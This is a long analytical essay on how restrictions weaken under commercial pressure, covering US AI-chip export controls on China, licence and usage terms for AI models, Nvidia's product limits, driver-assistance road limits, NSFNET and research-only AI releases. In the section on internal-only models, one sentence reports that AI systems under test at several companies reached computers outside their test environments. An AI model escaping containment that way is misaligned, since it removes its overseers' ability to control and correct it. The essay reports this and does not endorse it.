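The controls on AI chips have changed direction more often than any of these. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to sell the fastest AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted models but exchanged data more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which became famous for its low cost, on 2,048 H800s.

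BIS closed this gap a year later by dropping the limit on data exchange, so that calculating speed alone could bring a chip under the rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the calculating speed of its H100 but more memory, making it good at running already-trained models. Each time, Nvidia designed its chip to fit the published limits, much as software companies had once built products around 40-bit keys.

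China accounted for $17.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13% of the total. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would also need a licence to export the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips that it could no longer sell. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration reversed its policy three months later. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

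Officials defended the reversal by arguing that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that it was better to keep them dependent on American technology. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas analysts had expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s in China in 2024. By the usual test for foreign availability, Huawei's chips were too few to make the control ineffective. The H20 had also not changed between April and July, so the reversal looks like erosion of the control.

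### The H200 and the government's share

In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, later told members of Congress that the administration had first proposed 50%, that he had suggested 15%, and that he had eventually accepted 25%, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government had the chips, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States and charged a 25% import tariff on them.

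This arrangement made the fifth premise true in an unusually direct way, since the gatekeeper now earned money from each sale it approved. It isn't clear how much the money influenced decisions, because even a few billion dollars is little to the US government, and the administration also wanted good relations with Beijing. But officials do seem to have been in a hurry. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* quotes three people who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

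In November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee made public the licensing records for AI chip sales to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. BIS issued the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, and the records marked them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

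In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the H200 chips had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The Chinese government had been delaying them by requiring its own import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under those licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of the chips that Washington had licensed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

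Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2% of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. If each chip cost about $30,000, Nvidia sold about 80,000 of them, compared with the nearly 580,000 H200s that the Commerce Department had licensed. Nvidia then stopped the shipments, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

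Chinese customers had not found a chip as good as Nvidia's from another supplier. A competing encryption program needed only a few good programmers, but a competing AI chip needs some of the most complicated factories in the world, and the United States and its allies also restrict the machines used in those factories. Beijing preferred building demand for its own chip industry to relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). American restrictions gave China a reason to build that industry, and China kept building it after the United States lifted them.

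### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies that want the best chips have mainly got them from Nvidia's other customers. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The licensing system may also have helped smugglers, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee says Nvidia asked permission to sell through companies that might be fronts for smuggling.

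A Chinese company can also rent the chips. It can send its data to a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, train its model there and download the result, without any chips entering China. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer quoted in the article, says the training may have taken place in data centres abroad. If so, Chinese companies rented the capability that the restriction on sales was meant to deny them.

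The government tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold, which is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several small sites. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

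The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote this rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The decision to tighten the control came from outside the office that had hurried to approve sales. Congress was also demanding records and questioning Huang. Pressure from Nvidia could win over some officials without deciding the outcome, because several other bodies could intervene.

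Much more money depends on this rule than on the H200 licences. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion the following year, whereas licensed sales to China at their latest quarterly rate would have brought in less than $10 billion. Kress said demand for newer chips would make up the loss. The rule costs Nvidia little while it can sell every chip it makes to somebody else, but it will have a much stronger reason to fight the rule if demand elsewhere weakens. Data-centre operators in Singapore and Malaysia can't replace their Chinese customers so easily, and operators already serving those customers above the threshold have until February 2027 to get a licence.

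## Licence terms and limits built into products

The rule on rented chips works only if someone can tell who is using a data centre and how much computing they are doing. The fourth premise of the argument from commercial pressure is that restrictions weaken because breaches are hard to see or easy to commit. A government can at least investigate and prosecute breaches. A private company that wants to limit what customers do with its product can write the limit into a licence or build the product so that the excluded use doesn't work.

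### Amplifiers for homes and cinemas

Written limits have their firmest legal basis in patent law. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. The owner can give up part of that right by granting a licence, and a field-of-use clause restricts the licence to one line of business. For example, the owner of a patented glue could license one firm to make it for surgeons and another to make it for carpenters.

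In *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a clause that limited a patent licence to home use. A patent pool controlled the rights to amplifiers that could be used in both home radios and cinemas. It gave Western Electric and one other company exclusive rights to the commercial market, including cinemas, and licensed about fifty manufacturers to make amplifiers for home use. One of these manufacturers, the American Transformer Company, sold amplifiers to General Talking Pictures for cinemas, although both companies knew that the licence didn't allow it. The Court treated the sale as if the manufacturer had no licence, which meant that the manufacturer had infringed the patents. The buyer had also infringed them, because it knew the facts.

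An official on the patent owners' side testified that the same equipment could work in many fields, and a radio amateur could have used the amplifiers in dispute. Justice Hugo Black, who dissented, thought this counted against the clause. General Talking Pictures had bought a standard product from a company that was entitled to make it. Black argued that if General Talking Pictures had changed its mind and kept the amplifiers out of cinemas, nobody could have called either company an infringer, so the case depended on what they were thinking at the time of the sale.

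The clause was also fairly easy to enforce. The pool had only about fifty manufacturers to watch, and cinemas were open to the public. Western Electric stood to lose business whenever another company supplied a cinema, so commercial pressure helped to enforce the restriction. If an AI company forbids customers to use its model for legal advice, no other company has that reason to look for breaches, unless the developer has sold it exclusive rights to the legal market.

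### What a company gives up when it sells

The 1938 decision left open whether a patent owner could restrict people who bought the product in an ordinary, lawful sale. Two later cases mostly settled the question by applying the principle of exhaustion, under which an authorised sale ends the patent owner's rights over the item sold.

LG Electronics had licensed Intel to make and sell chips that used its patents. A separate agreement required Intel to warn customers that the licence didn't cover computers combining Intel chips with other companies' parts. Quanta, a computer manufacturer, received the warning and built such computers anyway. In *Quanta Computer v. LG Electronics* (2008), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Quanta. LG had not limited Intel's right to sell to customers who planned these combinations, so the sales were authorised and ended LG's patent rights over those chips,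 despite the warning. The judges did not decide whether LG could have sued for breach of contract instead.

The printer maker Lexmark used both a contract and a built-in limit. It took about 20% off the price of a toner cartridge for customers who promised in writing to use it once and return it only to Lexmark. A microchip in the cartridge was meant to prevent reuse. Other companies acquired the empty cartridges, bypassed the chips, and refilled and sold the cartridges for less than Lexmark charged for new ones. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge ended when Lexmark sold it. Lexmark could still enforce its contracts against the customers who had signed them, but not against the refillers, who had not.

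Neither ruling overturned the decision on amplifiers. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Announces 'Uniform and Automatic' Rule for Patent Exhaustion* explains that a patent owner can still sue when a manufacturer sells outside its licensed field, because the owner never authorised that sale. So the owner can control the manufacturers it licenses, but not the people who buy finished goods from them.

An AI company that runs its model on its own computers avoids this problem because it never hands the model over. A company that publishes the weights is in a worse position than Lexmark, because Lexmark started with a patent.

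### Licences that list forbidden uses

An ordinary open-source licence lets people use software for any purpose. A behavioural-use licence also lets people copy and change a model, but it forbids certain uses, such as harassing people or writing malware. One common licence of this type also forbids using the model to give medical advice. Other developers put such restrictions in a separate usage policy.

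In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. Of the almost 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1% had a behavioural-use licence and 61.5% an open-source one. The researchers also ran a website where developers created 308 licences in 14 months by choosing from 25 standard clauses. Developers often forbade disinformation, and less often forbade uses connected with warfare, injury or death. McDuff and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to imagine a text model killing anyone. If so, developers' choices reflect the harms they can imagine, which may not match the actual danger.

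Restrictions on popular models are patchy too. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. The documentation mentioned a usage policy for only 21.2% of them, while 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence. Such licences conflict with use restrictions because the standard definition of open source forbids discrimination against any field of activity.

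Some developers publish both a licence and a usage policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the models' documentation doesn't mention it. Most Qwen models come with the Apache licence, which gives everyone broad and unconditional rights, so someone who downloads one and ignores the policy may not be breaking any binding term.

### Whether courts would enforce the terms

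Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that even a carefully drafted restriction may be hard to enforce in court.

A normal software licence depends on copyright. Copying someone else's program without permission is illegal, and the licence gives permission on certain conditions. A user who breaks those conditions loses the permission and can be sued for infringement. American law grants copyright only to human authors and doesn't extend it to procedures or methods of operation. People choose the data and the training method for an AI model, but a program sets the weights, and the weights work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Henderson and Lemley conclude that copyright probably doesn't cover the weights. The company that made the model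 probably has no copyright in the model's outputs either, and many companies sign over to their users whatever rights they might have. If there is no copyright in the weights, people who download them don't need the company's permission, and the company can't punish them by withdrawing it.

A contract can exist without a copyright, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. If one person downloads a model and passes it to another, the second person may not have agreed to any terms. Federal copyright law can also override a contract that tries to create a private substitute for copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California relied on this principle to reject claims by the social network X against a company that had copied and sold X users' public posts. American courts disagree about how broadly copyright law overrides contracts.

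Henderson and Lemley expect terms that forbid competition, such as bans on using a model's outputs to train a rival, to be the least likely to be enforced. They think courts are more likely to enforce terms against impersonation, malware or unauthorised professional advice, which protect the public and have less to do with copying. A restriction to low-stakes uses would consist largely of such protective terms, so parts of it might be enforceable against a customer who had signed up directly.

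Henderson and Lemley found that, as of early 2025, no model maker had gone to court to seek damages or an injunction for a breach of its terms. People had used open image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, which the licences prohibited. San Francisco's city attorney sued some of the websites responsible, but the model makers did not. Cost can't fully explain this, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world. Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies are in an awkward position to sue because they train on other people's websites, sometimes in breach of those websites' terms, and a ruling in favour of strict enforcement could be used against them.

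Microsoft came close to being an exception in December 2024, when it sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to make forbidden images with its AI service. A court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. But Microsoft based its case largely on laws against hacking, which wouldn't apply to a paying customer who merely ignored the usage policy. In 2026 Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent on whether copyright covers model weights.

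Companies have more often enforced their terms by cutting off access. OpenAI closed the account of a developer who had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a 2024 presidential candidate. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken terms that included a ban on building competing services. That fits Henderson and Lemley's prediction that companies would enforce terms against competition before terms against misuse.

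Companies that run their own models don't always use their control over them to enforce their terms. Several companies' terms prohibited unsupervised medical, financial or legal advice, but Henderson and Lemley report that the models didn't refuse requests for it. If the companies knew this, their restrictions had already weakened.

### Seeing what people do with a model

Enforcement also requires someone to notice the breach. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for checking whether people obey behavioural-use licences as "severely lacking". Existing software can detect licensed code in a program but is much less useful for finding out how people use the program. The researchers suggest a public channel for complaints, "fingerprints" that identify a model, and watermarks, which are hidden patterns in its output. Fingerprints and watermarks would help a developer prove that its model wrote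 a particular lease, but they wouldn't show whether the lease was written for a play or to rent out a flat.

McDuff and colleagues warn that developers may start to make their models perform badly in forbidden areas. That would replace a domain restriction with a capability restriction, which needs much less enforcement.

Licence terms can have some effect even when nobody enforces them. Henderson and Lemley note that companies may obey a doubtful term to avoid a lawsuit they would probably win, and that people often feel bound by contracts a court wouldn't enforce. Many of the customers excluded by a low-stakes restriction are hospitals, banks and law firms. They have lawyers who read licences, and a dissatisfied employee or patient could expose a breach. A written ban is probably more effective against a hospital than against a fraudster. But it would do little to stop the millions of people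 who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms, because nobody is likely to sue them.

### Gaming cards in data centres

Nvidia has tried both licence terms and built-in limits on its gaming cards, which turned out to work well for AI. In December 2017 it changed the licence for the cards' driver, the software a computer needs to run them, to forbid most use in data centres, for which it sold other cards at much higher prices. The licence also covered the Titan V, a $2,999 card launched that month with the same chip as a data-centre card that cost roughly three times as much.

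Nvidia sold the cards outright, so the Lexmark ruling earlier that year would have stopped it from using patents to control what buyers did with them. But Nvidia licensed the driver rather than selling it, and copyright plainly covers code written by people. The clause therefore had a firmer legal basis than a restriction on AI weights does.

The clause was still hard to enforce, because the driver ran just as well in a data centre. Nvidia also left the term "data centre" undefined and told reporters that it didn't intend to stop researchers from using the cards for small non-commercial projects. The largest cloud companies, which depend on Nvidia for supplies, mainly rent out its data-centre cards, though they might have done so anyway because those cards have more memory and suit heavy use better. Smaller services openly rent out gaming cards by the hour, and Nvidia kept the clause for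 years without publicly penalising any of them.

The 2017 licence made an exception for data centres that used the cards to "mine" cryptocurrency, which involves performing repetitive calculations. But by 2021 miners were buying up cards that gamers wanted. In February Nvidia released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the card's mining speed by about half. It offered miners a separate line of cards and soon added the limiter to most of its new gaming cards.

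Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally lifted the limit on some machines. Mining programs recovered much of the lost speed later that year, and by May 2022 one program's developers said it restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia reportedly dropped the limiter in a driver released the next month. This relaxation was justified because there was no longer a reason to keep the limiter, though leakage had already made it nearly useless.

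A built-in limit makes a breach harder at first, but one successful attack can let everyone who owns the product get around it. A miner only had to download a program to get past the limiter, whereas each company that breaks a licence has to take its own legal risk. Even so, the limiter slowed mining through much of the boom, and the problem it addressed disappeared four months after the limiter stopped working. Demand for a dangerous use of AI is unlikely to end so soon after a limit fails.

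Hardware differences have lasted better. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, the RTX 4090, lacks the fast link that let its predecessor share work with a second card, and it has less than a third of the memory of the H100. Whatever Nvidia's reasons for this design, the card's owner can't add memory through a software update.

### Cars and the roads they may use

Two American carmakers took different approaches to limiting driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. Tesla stated in its manuals that Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system, was meant for motorways without cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on almost anywhere the car could detect lane markings. General Motors launched Super Cruise in 2017 with software that restricted it to motorways the company had mapped, and with a camera that checked whether the driver was watching the road.

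Tesla's cars had satellite navigation and a map, so they could easily detect when drivers breached the limits on where Autopilot should be used. In 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car, on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the road ahead. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't make rules, recommended that carmakers build in limits to keep such systems on the roads they were designed for. Tesla said it was up to the driver to decide where the system was suitable. In 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Florida, and that driver died too.

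The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates cars, investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and identified at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that drivers could use so widely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update. The update added warnings and checks, including some for use away from motorways, but didn't confine Autopilot to motorways. The regulator soon opened a second inquiry into whether the update was enough.

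These findings don't prove that the map made Super Cruise safer. Far more cars had Autopilot, and GM's camera may have mattered more than its map. Ford also confines its hands-free system to mapped motorways, and the regulator began investigating it in 2024 after two fatal crashes. A map can keep a system off unsuitable roads, but it can't make the system safe on the others. The company can also add roads to the map. Super Cruise began with about 130,000 miles of road in the United States and Canada, and by 2024 GM was planning to cover about 750,000, including some roads without a central barrier.

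A regulator can tighten such a limit quickly, as California did in November 2026. Waymo needs a state permit to run its driverless taxis there. On 5 November three of its cars entered a section of Highway 101 closed for construction, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

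California's freeway ban on Waymo covers both paid rides and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so the company can't keep driving there by calling its trips tests. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the order didn't apply. Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once that year.

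The state acted six days after the incident on Highway 101, whereas the federal investigation of Autopilot took more than two and a half years. California could act by changing a permit, and Waymo could then keep its whole fleet off the freeways without persuading any drivers. Other motorists can also easily recognise and film a Waymo on a freeway, as one did on Highway 280. The department loses no fare revenue by forbidding rides. Waymo wants to resume freeway rides, so the next question is what evidence of improvement the department will require.

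### Who pays for a breach

Waymo bears much of the cost of its restriction and, because it operates the cars, would probably bear the cost of breaking it too. Tesla's written advice left most of the responsibility with drivers, but a federal jury in Miami partly rejected that division in August 2025. The case concerned a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot looked away to find his phone and his car killed a woman standing beside the road. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla designed the system for motorways but chose not to keep it off other roads. The jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Tesla contested the verdict.

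AI companies' terms put much of the risk on users. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied 86 AI tools and found such terms for all of them. Almost all the terms let the company demand compensation from users who break certain promises, for instance by infringing someone's copyright. Most also rule out negligence claims against the company and limit the damages it might have to pay. The great majority let the company change the terms whenever it likes.

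This gives a company a reason to keep a restriction in its terms without enforcing it. Suppose the terms forbid legal advice but the company's model gives it anyway. The company collects subscriptions from people who want legal advice, and if someone loses their home by following it, the company can point out that the user broke the rules. Lifting the ban would remove that defence, and enforcing it would lose customers. Commercial pressure may therefore produce only leakage, with no change to the wording of the restriction. If courts applied the Miami jury's reasoning to AI, a company that only prohibited a dangerous use when it could have blocked it would have to pay part of the damages.

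## Systems released for research only

A company that worries about misuse can forbid specific uses in its terms, such as legal advice, or go further and release its system for research only, which excludes all commercial uses. But "research" can describe who uses a system, what they use it for, or how finished its maker thinks it is. A chemist at a drug company who tests a model on a published molecule is doing research. If she then tests it on one of the company's secret molecules, she is still doing research, but she is also developing a product.

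### A network for universities

The closest precedent is NSFNET, a computer network that the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored from 1985 to 1995. The NSF, an American agency that funds basic research, used it to connect universities to its supercomputers, and the network grew into a major part of the early internet. From 1987, Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, built and ran the network's backbone (the long-distance lines between regional networks) with IBM and the telephone company MCI. Regional networks could use the backbone for free if their traffic complied with the NSF's acceptable use policy.

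The policy permitted open research and education, including by company laboratories that took part in open scholarly work. Its two main bans, reproduced in Living Internet's *acceptable use policy*, were on for-profit activities outside those purposes and on "extensive use for private or personal business". A manufacturer could announce a new product for researchers but couldn't advertise it.

NSF's acceptable use policy restricted the backbone by domain. A professor could use it to write to a co-author but not to run a consulting business. Routers had a message's source and destination but no information about why someone had sent it, so the operator could refuse traffic from a whole network but largely had to trust the people inside an approved one. According to BTW Media's *the acceptable use policy as an invisible allocation rule*, NSF kept the power to interpret the policy, and regional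 networks included acceptable-use terms in their dealings with customers.

Some people got around the policy easily. In *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, an email discussion about internet history, Inbar (2015) recalls being unable to chat directly from Brandeis University with friends on a commercial provider, but still reaching them through chat servers that relayed messages between the two sides. In the same discussion, Grudin (2015) remembers remarking on commercial traffic during a 1993 visit to a California research institute and hearing that lax enforcement was the reason. These are memories from two decades later, and they don't show how much business traffic got through.

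NSF also loosened the wording. Until mid-1990, traffic had to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities". The next version referred to supporting research and education in and among academic institutions. According to a follow-up message in the discussion, this small change was enough to let providers sign up customers without asking about their scholarly purpose.

### The operator's commercial arm

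Businesses wanted to reach the universities and one another. The email service MCI Mail got permission to connect in 1989 as an experiment. Start-ups such as PSINet and UUNET began selling internet access to companies at about the same time, using their own lines. In 1991 they and a third provider, CERFnet, set up the Commercial Internet Exchange, where members could swap traffic of any kind. But traffic to many of the places their customers wanted to reach had to cross the NSFNET backbone.

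The backbone's operators had commercial plans too. According to Merit's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019), Merit, IBM and MCI announced a non-profit company in September 1990, Advanced Network and Services (ANS), which ran the backbone as a subcontractor. In 1991 ANS created a for-profit subsidiary to sell commercial service over the same lines that carried NSF's traffic. NSF agreed, provided that research traffic didn't suffer and that commercial customers paid at least the average cost of carrying their traffic. Any surplus was to go into a fund for improving the network.

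Competitors, who had paid for their own networks, were furious that ANS could sell capacity on one that taxpayers had helped build. William Schrader, who ran PSINet, compared the arrangement to giving a federal park to the retailer Kmart. A House subcommittee chaired by Rick Boucher held hearings in March 1992, and ANS agreed that June to exchange traffic with the competitors' group. NSF's inspector general later found no serious problems in the management of the backbone but made 17 recommendations.

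Both sides in this dispute wanted commercial traffic. They were arguing about who would profit from it and on what terms.

### The 1992 law and the handover

NSF's legal powers were a further obstacle, because they covered networks for research and education. In October 1992 Congress passed the Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act, which let NSF support networks with substantial other uses if those uses tended to make the networks better for research and education. Commercial use could easily meet this condition, because companies would share the cost of the network. If 100 universities share a line that costs $1 million a year, each pays $10,000, but that falls to $2,500 if 300 companies join them.

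The ban's exact end date is unclear. NSF's website dated the policy change allowing commercial traffic to March 1991, but a copy of the policy dated June 1992 still restricted it. Curran (2015), answering a question about this contradiction, says that significant changes affecting commercial traffic came in both years. Exceptions therefore allowed some commercial traffic before the written ban was removed.

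NSF then planned to replace its backbone with ones run by private carriers, which would connect at a few exchange points. Regional networks would buy service from the carriers with a subsidy that shrank each year. NSF shut down its backbone on 30 April 1995 but kept a smaller high-speed network, run by MCI, for research that needed it.

Nearly every premise of the argument from commercial pressure was true of NSFNET. Business and research used the same wires, business use was worth more, rivals were selling access, violations were hard to detect, and the operator stood to gain from an exception. The restriction gave way, as expected. Ending it was justified, because it had protected a public subsidy rather than public safety, and by 1995 private carriers could carry the traffic without a subsidy. The restriction had also succeeded in one respect, by pushing businesses to buy from private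 carriers, which helped create the industry that replaced the backbone.

The 1991 deal with ANS was closer to erosion, because the subsidy still existed and the conditions on payment did not stop the operator from gaining an advantage over its competitors. But money could repair most of the harm, since a company that pays the full cost of its traffic no longer takes anything from the taxpayer. Paying full price for a dangerous AI model does not make it any less dangerous. NSFNET is therefore good evidence that commercial pressure can open up a research system, but poor evidence that this will turn out well for AI.

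### The first Llama

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters. Meta said that to prevent misuse it would license the models for non-commercial research and decide case by case which researchers could have the weights. By 3 March someone had posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

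Meta had limited both what the model could be used for and who could have it, but each approved researcher received a complete copy. If a company approves 1,000 people and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the files, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but it could not recall the ones people already had, and it was doubtful whether its licence bound people who had never agreed to it.

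Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops. Researchers at Stanford University turned the smallest into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. They too restricted their work to academic research, and soon withdrew the public demonstration because of its cost and its false answers.

On 18 July Meta released Llama 2 and allowed free commercial use, though companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Meta did not formally lift the restriction on the first Llama model, but it had given up research-only release as a policy less than five months after adopting it.

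There was some reason to think the danger had turned out to be small. The first Llama had circulated freely since March without any obvious disaster, which is better evidence of safety than the same record would be if the ban had kept the model from spreading. But spam and fake profiles are hard to trace to a particular model. Meta had also trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, although it published versions without that training too.

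Meta also had a commercial reason to let companies use its next model. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Giving Llama away lost Meta few sales, and it encouraged other developers to build on Meta's technology instead of a competitor's. The leak made it harder to keep the weights from people who would misuse them, but it did not require Meta to allow commercial use.

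### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It wanted to learn from the public's conversations what the system did well and badly, but unlike Meta, it did not ask users to be researchers or to do research. A student could use it for an essay and a lawyer for a letter, so the label was more a warning about quality than a restriction on use.

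A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already saying that the company would eventually have to charge for it because the computing costs were so high. The bank UBS estimated that about 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023. On 1 February OpenAI announced a subscription at $20 a month, and in March it began selling developers access to the model behind the chatbot. The free version still carried the words "research preview" in May. OpenAI released a version for large companies in August.

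OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million that October. The company was already selling closely related models when it launched ChatGPT and had never promised to keep the chatbot out of the market, so no restriction on use eroded, although the case is sometimes described as a research system escaping into commerce. The case does show how a popular free preview creates pressure to charge, because each new user adds to the cost of running it.

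### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The strictest way to limit a system to research is not to release it. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed that these could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

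OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The point about safety is sound, although a company deciding whether to release a model has an interest in playing down the option of keeping it internal. Keeping a model internal limits who can use it, but not what it can do or reach. In 2026, AI systems that several companies were still testing reached computers outside their test environments.

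An internal model can also do high-value work. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research, and an unreleased model lets it get the same results for $8 billion. The model is worth $2 billion a year even without customers, and more if it also brings the next product to market sooner. This is already happening to some extent. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop new ones.

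Research may be the most valuable use of AI. In Sytsma's simulations for RAND, explosive growth occurred in economies where AI agents did nearly all the research. A rule that confined such agents to research would prevent them from doing commercial work such as selling insurance, but would still allow them to design their successors.

An internal-only policy may withstand commercial pressure better than a ban on medical or legal work. The company gives up subscriptions but keeps the research gains, and it can still sell discoveries made with the model or share the model with a few chosen partners. Mills reports that some people favour keeping the strongest systems inside the companies and letting outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics and business. The policy would be much harder to keep if a rival released an equally strong model to everyone, because the company would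 then start losing customers.

### The research exemption in European law

The European Union's AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions, meaning approved trials with human participants outside a laboratory. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* warns that the boundaries between laboratory and real-world testing, and between scientific and commercial aims, are often blurred.

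Pistillo argues that neither exemption covers internal models in general. If a company gives a system to its own staff, that may count as putting it into service, which would end the exemption for earlier development. The exemption for scientific research would then apply only to AI built solely for that purpose. Since the act doesn't define scientific research, Pistillo borrows a distinction from European chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than product development. By that standard, deliberately training a flaw into a model to study the flaw would be scientific research. Using a model to improve the company's training methods would be product development, and the act could apply.

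Pistillo accepts that this line is unclear. Some pure science projects are enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN, and a method discovered out of curiosity may become the basis of the next commercial model. The exemption also gives companies a reason to describe as much of their work as possible as research. Commercial pressure can therefore widen the exemption without anyone asking to abolish the restriction.

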